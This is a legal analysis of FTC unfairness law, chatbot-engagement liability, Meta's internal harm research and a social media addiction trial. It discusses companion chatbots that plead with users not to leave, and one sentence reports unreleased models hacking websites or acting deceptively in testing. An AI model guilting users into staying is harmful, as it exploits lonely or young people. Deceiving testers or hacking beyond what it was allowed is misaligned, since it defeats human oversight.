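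In December 1980, with senators planning hearings on the subject, the FTC sent Congress a narrower account of its authority, the Unfairness Statement. The commissioners gave up the "unethical" criterion as a separate ground, reasoning that truly unscrupulous conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. A company's motives would have mattered most under that criterion. In 1994 Congress made consumer injury the legal test, in section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2022). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

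- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Whether a practice is unfair does not depend on what the company knew or wanted. A small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. The commissioners wrote in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, though they allowed for exceptions in extreme cases with tangible injury.

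The commissioners expected consumers to usually look after themselves, and meant to step in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Their examples included sellers who exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, for example by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients, and sellers who withhold or "fail to generate" critical data about a product's price or performance. On that view, a company's ignorance of its own product can be part of the unfair practice. The commissioners had in mind facts like the octane number of gasoline, so the agency would have to stretch the idea to cover a chatbot company that never studied dependence.

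Deception has a separate test, which the FTC (1983) set out in a policy statement. The agency must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove actual injury or intent to mislead.

### Harvester's silence about its tractors

The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) applied both tests to a company that had kept quiet about a known danger. Since 1939, Harvester had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors with the fuel tank above and behind the engine. Heat could boil the gasoline, and if the driver then loosened the cap, fuel could shoot out of the tank. In one company test it rose twenty feet. The record contained more than 90 incidents of this "fuel geysering". Twelve caused significant burns, and one of the twelve victims died.

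Reports of the danger reached Harvester in 1955, and its engineers began systematic tests. The company received its first report of an injury in 1957. The next year it described the problem in a bulletin to dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on to customers. By 1963 it was facing lawsuits over injuries and studying its accident files to prepare for trial. The FTC's administrative law judge, who heard the case first, concluded that from 1963 the company had a duty to tell its customers about the danger.

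That year Harvester added to its manuals a warning against removing the cap from a hot or running tractor. But the warning didn't mention geysering, and the company left the manuals for its older and more numerous models unchanged. It finally wrote to some 630,000 customers in August 1980, describing the danger plainly and offering a free new cap. The program cost about $2.8 million.

The administrative law judge had found Harvester's silence both deceptive and unfair, but on appeal the commissioners held that it was only unfair. They explained that silence can be deceptive when a seller tells half the truth, as when an advertiser of a baldness cure omits that most baldness is hereditary and untreatable. It can also be deceptive when the sale itself implies something false, because anyone who offers goods implies that they are reasonably fit for use and free of gross hazards. Neither applied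 to Harvester. Its tractors were still fit for use because their accident rate was below 0.001% over more than forty years. The commissioners called Harvester's silence a "pure omission", meaning silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. They didn't want to treat all such omissions as deception, since buyers can be wrong about almost anything and no seller can correct every mistake.

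Harvester's conduct met all three parts of the unfairness test. Burns this severe were a substantial injury even though few people suffered them, and a warning would have cost little by comparison. Whether farmers could reasonably have avoided the burns was harder to decide, because they were safe if they kept the cap secured while the engine was hot. But farmers often loosened the cap to check the fuel or stop a hissing noise. One testified, "Not in my wildest imagination had I thought that could happen." The commissioners reasoned that people can reasonably avoid an injury only if they understand both what precaution to take and why it is necessary.

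A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is like the line in Harvester's manual. It is accurate, but it doesn't warn users that long conversations might feed a delusion. At Harvester's rate of one known injury per roughly 108,000 tractors, a chatbot with 500 million users would injure more than 4,600 of them.

Harvester's knowledge of the hazard was not an element of the violation, but it made the case easier to prove. The commissioners counted the cost of investigating a hazard as part of the cost of disclosing it, so a company that has already run the tests has to pay for little more than the warning.

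Even so, the commissioners issued no order. The 1980 letters had already given customers all the relief an order could have provided, and the industry had moved to diesel, so Harvester was unlikely to repeat the violation. The commissioners also rejected a broader order covering hazards on all its farm equipment, because they expected the company to be "basically responsible" in future. Without an order, Harvester did not risk the penalties a company owes for each violation of a final order. It paid the government nothing, although it had known of the hazard for 25 years before it wrote to its customers.

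One commissioner, Paul Rand Dixon, had opposed bringing the case because Harvester had begun planning its safety program in 1979, before the agency became involved. But even Dixon found no evidence that the company had originally planned to connect its general message about gasoline fires with geysering. FTC staff may have suggested the connection and, if so, helped turn another vague warning into a useful one.

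### Where knowledge matters: penalties and refunds

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually owes no civil penalty. Section 45(m) gives the FTC two ways to seek one. If the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency must show "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45* paraphrases implied knowledge as "obvious notice". If no rule applies but the FTC has already condemned the same practice in a litigated order against someone else, the agency must prove that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. The agency sometimes sends companies its old decisions so they cannot later deny knowing.

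In both cases, the company must have known about the law, not only about the harm. A memo warning that a feature makes lonely users dependent does not show that anyone thought the feature was illegal. A memo from the company's lawyers might, but the company could usually claim privilege over it. The FTC also appears to have no rule on engagement optimization, so it would probably have to rely on another rule or statute that the chatbot violated.

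Section 57b lets a federal court order refunds or damages from a company that broke a rule, without proof that the company knew anything. If no rule covers the practice, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then satisfy a court that the practice was one that "a reasonable man would have known under the circumstances was dishonest or fraudulent". The agency doesn't have to prove what any particular executive thought, but it has to prove more than that the practice was dangerous. Harvester's conduct probably wouldn't have met that standard, because the company kept improving its warnings, even though they were inadequate.

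For decades the FTC could usually avoid this requirement by going straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section authorizes injunctions, but judges ordered refunds as well. Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, challenged one such order for $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorize such payments. So when no rule applies and a company refuses to settle, the agency now has to prove dishonesty to get customers' money back. Internal warnings are natural evidence of dishonesty because they show what a reasonable person at the company would have seen.

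### Ignored warnings at Epic Games and Amazon

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million to settle two FTC cases. That included a $275 million penalty for allegedly breaking the agency's rule on children's online privacy. In the same complaint, the FTC alleged that Epic's default settings were an unfair practice. The game turned on live voice and text chat by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers, and some of these young players allegedly suffered bullying, threats and harassment. According to the agency, employees had urged Epic as early as 2017 to make voice chat opt-in, and the company resisted.

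The other $245 million was for refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons led players to buy items by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic had ignored more than a million complaints, along with employees' concerns that the game was wrongly charging "huge" numbers of users. The agency brought this case under Section 5 alone. If Epic had not settled, the FTC would have had to meet the dishonesty test, and those warnings would have been some of its best evidence. No court decided whether they were enough.

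The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their informed consent and then made it hard for them to cancel. Cancelling took four pages and at least six clicks, in a process Amazon named Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. According to the FTC, executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would have hurt earnings. The agency also cited internal comments that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that unwanted subscriptions were "an unspoken cancer". Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial began, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing.

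The FTC had a stronger claim to money in the Amazon case than in Epic's billing case. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 statute, requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms, obtain consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. A violation counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek refunds without proving dishonesty. The employees' comments mattered mainly for the penalty, which required the agency to prove knowledge. The statute also applies to chatbot companies that sell subscriptions, but it covers only the subscription, not the conversations.

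The FTC alleged that employees at both Epic and Amazon noticed that a profitable design was working against customers. Staff at a chatbot company could notice the same thing after a change that lengthens conversations. But the injuries in the Epic refund case and at Amazon were mostly unwanted charges, which the agency could trace through billing records. It would find dependence on a chatbot much harder to measure.

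### The FTC's chatbot inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC began a study of companion chatbots. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025). Such orders compel companies to answer questions for a study, and the FTC can issue them without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

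The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer under oath. The commissioners asked for any plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and any connection the company had drawn between engagement and revenue. They also asked for the median and 95th-percentile lengths of chat sessions, since the 95th percentile would reveal heavy use that an average can hide. Each company had to provide its pre-release assessments of harm for each version of a product, the safeguards it had considered, its reasons for rejecting any of them, and the job title of whoever approved the release. The commissioners asked similar questions about monitoring after release.

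The answers would cover much of what a plaintiff needs to know about an ignored memo, including whether a senior person made the decision. A company that had assessed nothing would also have to say so under oath. But plaintiffs may never see the answers, because the FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. As of early December 2026, the FTC appears not to have published a report from the study.

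The agency has since opened an investigation that could lead to lawsuits. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on October 14, 2026. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, after incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in testing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the probe began that summer.

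On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in its models' design.

Engagement is not the reported focus of this investigation, but the marketing documents could still support a deception case if a company's public assurances about safety went beyond what its own tests supported. Eight states accused OpenAI of deception in a suit filed the same day as the subpoenas, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

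The FTC has brought a deception case about a chatbot. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency came closer to a case about harm to users in January 2025, when it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department over alleged risks to young people. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, objected that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed it, and the FTC does not appear to have sued any company for tuning a chatbot to hold users' attention.

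### A chatbot that pleads with users to stay

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that it's time for bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and asks how the user can leave after all they have shared. Researchers have found replies like this in real companion apps. Even if nobody at the company wrote the line, and the chatbot learned it because the company trained it to keep conversations going, the company could not defend itself by saying that it never intended to manipulate anyone.

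The FTC would first have to prove a substantial injury. Ten more minutes of chat is trivial for one person, and guilt is an emotional harm, which does not ordinarily count. The agency would have a stronger case if it could show months of lost sleep, a worsening illness, or subscription fees that users kept paying because canceling felt like abandoning a friend. The fees would be the easiest to prove. A small harm spread across millions of users might also qualify. The company's own A/B tests could help measure that harm by showing how many users said goodbye and were still chatting half an hour later, although some of them may have stayed because they were enjoying the chat.

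The company's strongest defense is that anyone can close the app. In the Unfairness Statement, the commissioners cited a case against a dance studio whose salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract, which is far more coercive than sending a sad message. They also wrote that they would act against undue influence in advertising and promotion only when it involved "substantial coercive-like practices" and significant injury.

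The FTC could answer by citing the tractor case, in which farmers knew how to keep a fuel cap closed but did not understand what could happen if they opened it. Likewise, a user may know that a companion is software without knowing that the company trained it to delay goodbyes. This argument is persuasive when the user is a child, believes the chatbot is conscious, or is isolated and in a crisis. Telling such users how the training works might not protect them. In a case about false cancer cures, the FTC banned the advertisements outright, partly because the patients were so susceptible. The argument is much weaker when the user is an ordinary adult who stays a little longer and goes to bed late.

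Companies would also point out that companion chatbots can comfort lonely people and that some users may like to feel missed. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against cutting children off from useful tools and recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These benefits are a good reason not to ban companion chatbots, but they are a weaker defense of the pleading, because the law weighs the benefits of the particular practice and a company could stop the pleading while keeping the companionship.

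Retraining a chatbot to stop pleading might also make it colder in conversations where warmth helps. The commissioners consider a remedy's drawbacks, including weaker incentives to innovate. But Meta's heart-trained models suggest that a chatbot can be popular without pleading.

The last objection is that the chatbot's reply is protected speech. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games, and a character who begs the player to stay is ordinary fiction. The government can prohibit misleading commercial speech, but commercial speech is mostly advertisements and offers to sell. A goodnight message usually isn't an offer to sell anything, though one that persuades a paying user not to cancel comes closer to commercial speech.

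The FTC has made this objection harder to answer. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems' answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). If the agency polices the political slant of chatbots' answers, companies can more plausibly argue that a case about emotional tone is also an attempt to control what chatbots may say.

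The agency would have a better chance challenging the chatbot's training than the wording of individual replies. It could seek an order against rewarding a chatbot for delaying users who have said they want to leave. The company might respond that choosing which replies to reward is an editorial decision, as social media platforms have argued about their feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices under its own content standards as expression, but it expressly did not address feeds that respond solely to how users behave online. A chatbot trained only to prolong conversations looks more like those feeds than like a platform applying content standards.

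## Meta's internal research: what was found, stopped and disclosed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs psychologists, economists and data scientists to study how its products affect people. Outsiders first saw much of their work in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen gave internal documents to Congress and the press. Far more became public through discovery in lawsuits accusing social media companies of harming young people. The most detailed account is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which six school districts asked a federal judge in California to let their claims against Meta and three other companies go to trial.

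The brief draws on hundreds of internal documents and depositions, but the districts' lawyers chose the quotations. The judge refused to dismiss the first district's case (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). That ruling means only that a jury could have found for the district. Meta settled the case in May 2026, before trial (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*, 2026). By then a Los Angeles jury had weighed similar documents in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*.

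### Surveys of compulsive use

In 2017 a data science intern surveyed 1,300 Facebook users, built a model from their answers and concluded that there were nearly 200,000 people whom Meta "could call addicted". The intern asked to discuss this with Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed and now runs Instagram. Mosseri later testified that he couldn't meet every intern. This is weak evidence of what the company knew, because the conclusion came from a junior employee's model and the one senior person who heard of it didn't pursue it.

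In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use" and matched their answers with a month of their activity data. Internally, Meta defined problematic use as frequent guilt or loss of control over Facebook, combined with harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The researchers estimated the prevalence at 55% for mild problematic use and 3.1% for severe. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, both received the results. In April 2019 a senior executive cited them when asking Zuckerberg for 24 more staff to work on well-being. According to the school districts' brief, Zuckerberg didn't answer, Mosseri wrote that Instagram wouldn't pay for it "any time soon", and the team got no new staff.

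Meta published research giving 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use. The districts call that figure false, and it is if mild cases count. Meta could answer that only severe cases fit its definition. Even if the figure is right, it can still be a deceptive half-truth, because readers could not have known from it that more than half of the users surveyed had reported milder problems.

In 2019 the researchers revised their questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and found problematic use in 12.5% of them. Both the questions and the sample had changed, so the fourfold difference from the earlier figure can't be read as growth in the problem. The estimate depends heavily on the definition, which is a reason to publish the range and not just the lowest figure. The districts say Meta never released the later result.

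### The teen surveys that Haugen disclosed

The best-known documents in Haugen's leak concerned teenagers on Instagram. For one study, researchers surveyed 2,503 users aged 13 to 17, a sample meant to be representative. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% said the thoughts had started on Instagram, so the share of all teenagers surveyed was much smaller.

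Newspapers quoted a slide from a survey of 22,410 users that read "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", which readers could mistake for a finding about all teen girls. Meta pointed out that the figure covered only girls who had said they struggled with body image. Its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, wrote in September 2021 that on 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Raychoudhury added that some of the leaked research relied on only 40 teenagers.

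These criticisms of the headlines are fair, but they are less useful against a failure-to-warn claim. A product that comforts some lonely teenagers can still harm others, and parents may want to know which group their child is in. The criticism about small samples applies to the interviews that supplied many of the leak's most vivid quotations, but not to the two surveys above.

The surveys recorded what teenagers believed had caused their feelings, without comparing them to similar teenagers who didn't use Instagram. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. A girl may blame Instagram for a feeling that began at school, or fail to notice how the app affects her. The surveys can therefore prove that Meta was aware of a risk, but not that Instagram caused the harm. According to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the leak, Zuckerberg received a presentation on the findings in 2020.

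After the leak, Meta released copies of the slides with notes that played down their conclusions. One author testified that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing". Another employee was angry that the company wouldn't take responsibility for users' bad experiences, but still distinguished between a real problem and proof of its cause, writing, "I understand why they have to defend against the causal claim externally".

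### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta designed Project Mercury, an experiment that could directly test the effects of stopping Facebook and Instagram use. Meta ran the project with the survey firm Nielsen. Researchers planned to randomly assign people to stop using both apps for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of stopping. The researchers planned to combine survey answers with usage data from the apps and from participants' phones.

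In pilot results available by September 2020, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others). Meta then halted the project. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' allegation that Meta did so because it had found causal evidence of harm. Internally, Meta attributed the result to "the existing media narrative around the company". The company has since said it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

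Meta's objection is reasonable. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, whereas patients in a blinded drug trial don't know whether they are taking the medicine or a placebo. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and may report feeling better for that reason alone. Random selection doesn't remove this effect. The pilot also lasted only a week and covered Facebook, not Instagram. The brief doesn't give the pilot's sample size or how much better people felt.

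But Meta's researchers could have foreseen this problem when they designed the study, and at the time they considered their design "of much higher quality" than outside work. They could also have tried to measure the effect, for instance by asking people beforehand what they expected to feel. Some colleagues doubted the company's explanation. Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible" to blame the whole effect on media coverage. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. A third worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company.

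The pilot is the closest these files come to a causal finding, but its result is provisional. It is better evidence for a negligence claim, because a reasonable company with that result might well have run the full experiment. Stopping the pilot does not by itself prove concealment, because researchers often abandon pilots that have design problems.

To show concealment, the districts rely on what Meta told the Senate three months later. Senators had asked whether Facebook was able to determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered "No" to both questions. The pilot doesn't directly contradict those answers, because it tested whether a break from Facebook changed people's moods, and the brief's account doesn't suggest that it singled out teenage girls. But the senators had asked what Meta was able to find out, and two years earlier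 it had matched survey answers to usage records for 20,000 people. On that reading, its answers are hard to defend, though fraud would also require proof that someone meant to mislead.

No court has decided that question. The same federal judge let the states' case against Meta go to trial, but the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* made no finding on any specific statement because neither side had identified which statements were at issue.

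### Béjar's surveys and warnings

Arturo Béjar, who had led Facebook's Protect and Care team for years and later returned to Meta as a consultant, pressed the company to ask users about their experiences instead of relying on counts of posts that broke its rules. Meta had done some of this in 2019, when it surveyed 30,000 Instagram users and found that teenagers had significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas. In 2021 it surveyed nearly 250,000 users, and 6.7% of them, including 8.4% of those aged 13 to 15, said they had come across self-harm or suicide content in the past week.

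The districts contrast this with Meta's public reports, which estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. But the two numbers measure different things. Meta's public figure is a share of all views, so at a rate of 0.05%, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week would come across a forbidden one about every two weeks. Users may also have counted posts that the rules allow. Both figures could be accurate, but Meta had a number closer to what a parent would want to know and published the more reassuring one. One former employee testified that the company's public data gave a "deliberately incomplete picture".

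In October 2021, the week Haugen testified to Congress, Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg. He reported that 51% of Instagram users said they had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, and that 39.4% of those aged 13 to 15 had experienced negative social comparison. He proposed solutions and asked for funding. According to the brief, Zuckerberg never replied.

Clegg had also written to Zuckerberg that August, calling Meta's well-being work "under-staffed and fragmented", and sent a smaller request in November. The districts say neither request led to new staff.

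For punitive damages, these letters matter more than the surveys because they were addressed to Zuckerberg, whose disregard of a danger would count as Meta's own. They are weaker evidence of the danger itself. A "bad or harmful experience" can be anything from an unpleasant comment to a sexual approach, so the 51% figure doesn't show how many users were seriously hurt. Declining one budget request also doesn't prove that Meta did nothing, and the company could try to show that it spent the money on other protections. It regularly cites the protections it has built. When it settled the school district's case, for example, its spokesperson pointed to Teen Accounts and parental controls, Legal Reader reports.

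Meta also says it kept researching, and the plaintiffs' own evidence supports this. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the United States said social media could be addictive. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. Early results suggested that 37% used Instagram with little attention, perhaps out of habit, and that 28% had trouble controlling their use. Parental supervision made no measurable difference to either. These findings don't amount to a diagnosis of addiction, but the continued research makes it hard to accuse Meta of refusing to investigate. According to the school districts' brief, however, Meta never disclosed the results of the 2023 study, which strengthens the accusation that it concealed its findings.

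The 2023 study began only after "a senior leadership-level legal escalation", in the words of an internal document. One researcher didn't want to give the study a catchy acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked.

### The virtual-reality researchers

A Senate hearing in September 2025 focused mainly on lawyers' influence on Meta's research. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Judiciary subcommittee that after Haugen's leak the legal department had begun screening, and sometimes blocking, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother through Meta's headset. Sattizahn alleged that a superior ordered the recording and written record of the teenager's remarks deleted.

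Meta replied that the researchers had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

One family's interview can't show how often such approaches happen. But if a court found that someone had ordered the destruction of a record of what a child experienced, that order would be far more direct evidence of concealment than an unpublished survey. Privacy law might explain deleting the recording, but it would be a poor reason not to keep an anonymous note that a child had reported the danger, which the company's safety staff could have used. The number of approved studies doesn't settle the matter, because the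 allegation is about what lawyers removed or prevented.

### The crime-fraud ruling

Six weeks after the hearing, a D.C. Superior Court judge ruled on similar written evidence. The District of Columbia had sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer-protection law. Meta handed over four documents during discovery, then demanded them back, claiming attorney-client privilege. On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams held that the crime-fraud exception to the privilege applied, in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

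The documents are messages between researchers, written between November 2022 and July 2023, that relay advice from Meta's lawyers. Two describe advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth is about legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers' advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit", and that they gave it while Meta was already facing lawsuits over the same harms.

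Williams rejected two of the District's arguments: that Meta had described the documents too vaguely in its privilege log, and that it had waived privilege through its public statements. One such statement was Clegg's denial in 2021 that Meta commissioned research and then brushed it under the carpet. The denial might be evidence of deception, but it didn't reveal any legal advice.

To invoke the crime-fraud exception, the District needed only probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that Meta had sought legal help for wrongdoing and misused it. Williams read the exception broadly, to cover crime, fraud and other misconduct incompatible with a fair legal process. The judge thought that advice to change research to obscure Meta's liability met that test, but noted in a footnote that the court did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta disagreed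 with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

*Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and told Meta that it could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages. Within ten days, two courts in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the trade group NetChoice, which supported Meta on appeal, summarize those rulings in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The federal court had sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed.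 The state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on what to study, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or hides it in litigation.

The Chamber and NetChoice argue that under Williams's approach almost any advice on reducing legal risk could lose its protection. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, for instance, and that advice can make documents more accurate as well as less damaging. The California courts' test is clearer because it depends on whether evidence was lost, not on whether advice made a lawsuit harder to win. But it also protects a company whose lawyers prevent a study from starting, because there is no evidence to lose. Under the Los Angeles ruling, plaintiffs can still tell a jury what Meta studied and that it didn't publish the results, but they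 can't show the jury the legal advice that may explain why.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals left Williams's orders in place on July 16, 2026. Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before a case ends. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges would have granted it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, so they did not have to decide whether Williams was right. Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026) reports that the District joined a multistate settlement on August 26 that resolved its lawsuit. The ruling therefore stands, but it doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the finding of probable cause will probably never be tested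 at trial in that case.

The District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said when announcing the settlement that Meta's internal research had "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. That overstates what the research showed, since it consisted mostly of surveys and one short pilot.

Several states were meanwhile trying their own case against Meta before a California jury. Their lawyers showed that Instagram's in-house counsel had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before it went to Mosseri, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. If that is true, plaintiffs can't prove that he disregarded the figures, but the deletion suggests that someone understood them well enough to keep them from him. In September 2026 the federal court ordered Meta to review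 its privilege claims on 300 more documents, after plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' abbreviation for attorney-client privilege.

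## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: a jury decides on failure to warn

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in a lawsuit accusing social media companies of addicting a young user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, appears in court papers as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before trial. Hers was a bellwether trial, held early to help both sides judge how many similar cases may go. About 2,000 related suits were pending, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social* (2026).

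Judge Carolyn Kuhl had decided that social media platforms are not products, so Kaley's product liability claims never reached the jury, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. That left the jury with negligence and negligent failure to warn. A design-defect claim requires no proof of what a company knew, but for the negligence claims Kaley's lawyers had to show what a reasonable company in each defendant's position would have known and done.

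### Separating design from content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so a suit over particular photos or videos would probably have failed. Kaley's lawyers instead challenged features of the apps, such as infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, notifications and beauty filters.

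Kuhl first let this theory go forward in October 2023, though she later held that Section 230 protected some features. All four companies asked her to end the case before trial, but the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused in November 2025. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led Kaley to other people's posts. Kuhl answered that a company can be liable for a feature that compels someone to keep looking, even if the posts were harmful too. Kaley had also testified that she chose Instagram over Facebook because she liked the content. Kuhl said that might explain why Kaley started using Instagram, but there was evidence that its features had affected her continued use.

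The companies also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that the First Amendment protects arranging posts as a form of expression. Kuhl distinguished endless scrolling from an editor's selection because scrolling affects how people use an app regardless of which posts they see. Snap cited a 2025 federal appeals ruling that a state ban on showing a post's like count regulates speech. Kuhl replied that the plaintiffs were challenging notifications that allegedly manipulated how long they spent on the app, not the display of likes.

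Design and content are hard to separate in practice. Infinite scroll, for example, would hold nobody's attention without posts. At trial, Kaley testified that she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes she had, which is close to the feature that Kuhl had set aside. Kuhl let the jury decide what had caused the harm and repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, but nobody can check how well they followed that instruction.

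### The evidence on each side

Kaley said she started using YouTube at 6. News reports differ on whether she joined Instagram at 9 or 11, both below its minimum age of 13. She told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child, withdrew from friends and family, and couldn't concentrate at school. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with others and used filters to improve her looks. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the court a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted, many of them filtered.

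Lanier's team also showed jurors Meta's internal documents. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that some were under 13, but they don't show that Meta knew it was hurting them. In his closing argument, Lanier cited other documents that he said showed senior people at Meta and Google were aware of the harm.

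Mark Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people who weren't having a good experience would "keep using the product". That is a reasonable point about most products, but it only holds if people can easily stop, which is in dispute when someone claims addiction. In Meta's own surveys, some users had reported feeling that they had lost control of their use. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also testified, but YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, did not.

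Meta's main defense was Kaley's family life. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause" of her illness. The records of abuse are serious evidence, since abuse is a well-established cause of depression. The therapists' silence is weaker evidence, because a therapist who never asked about Instagram would have had little reason to write about it.

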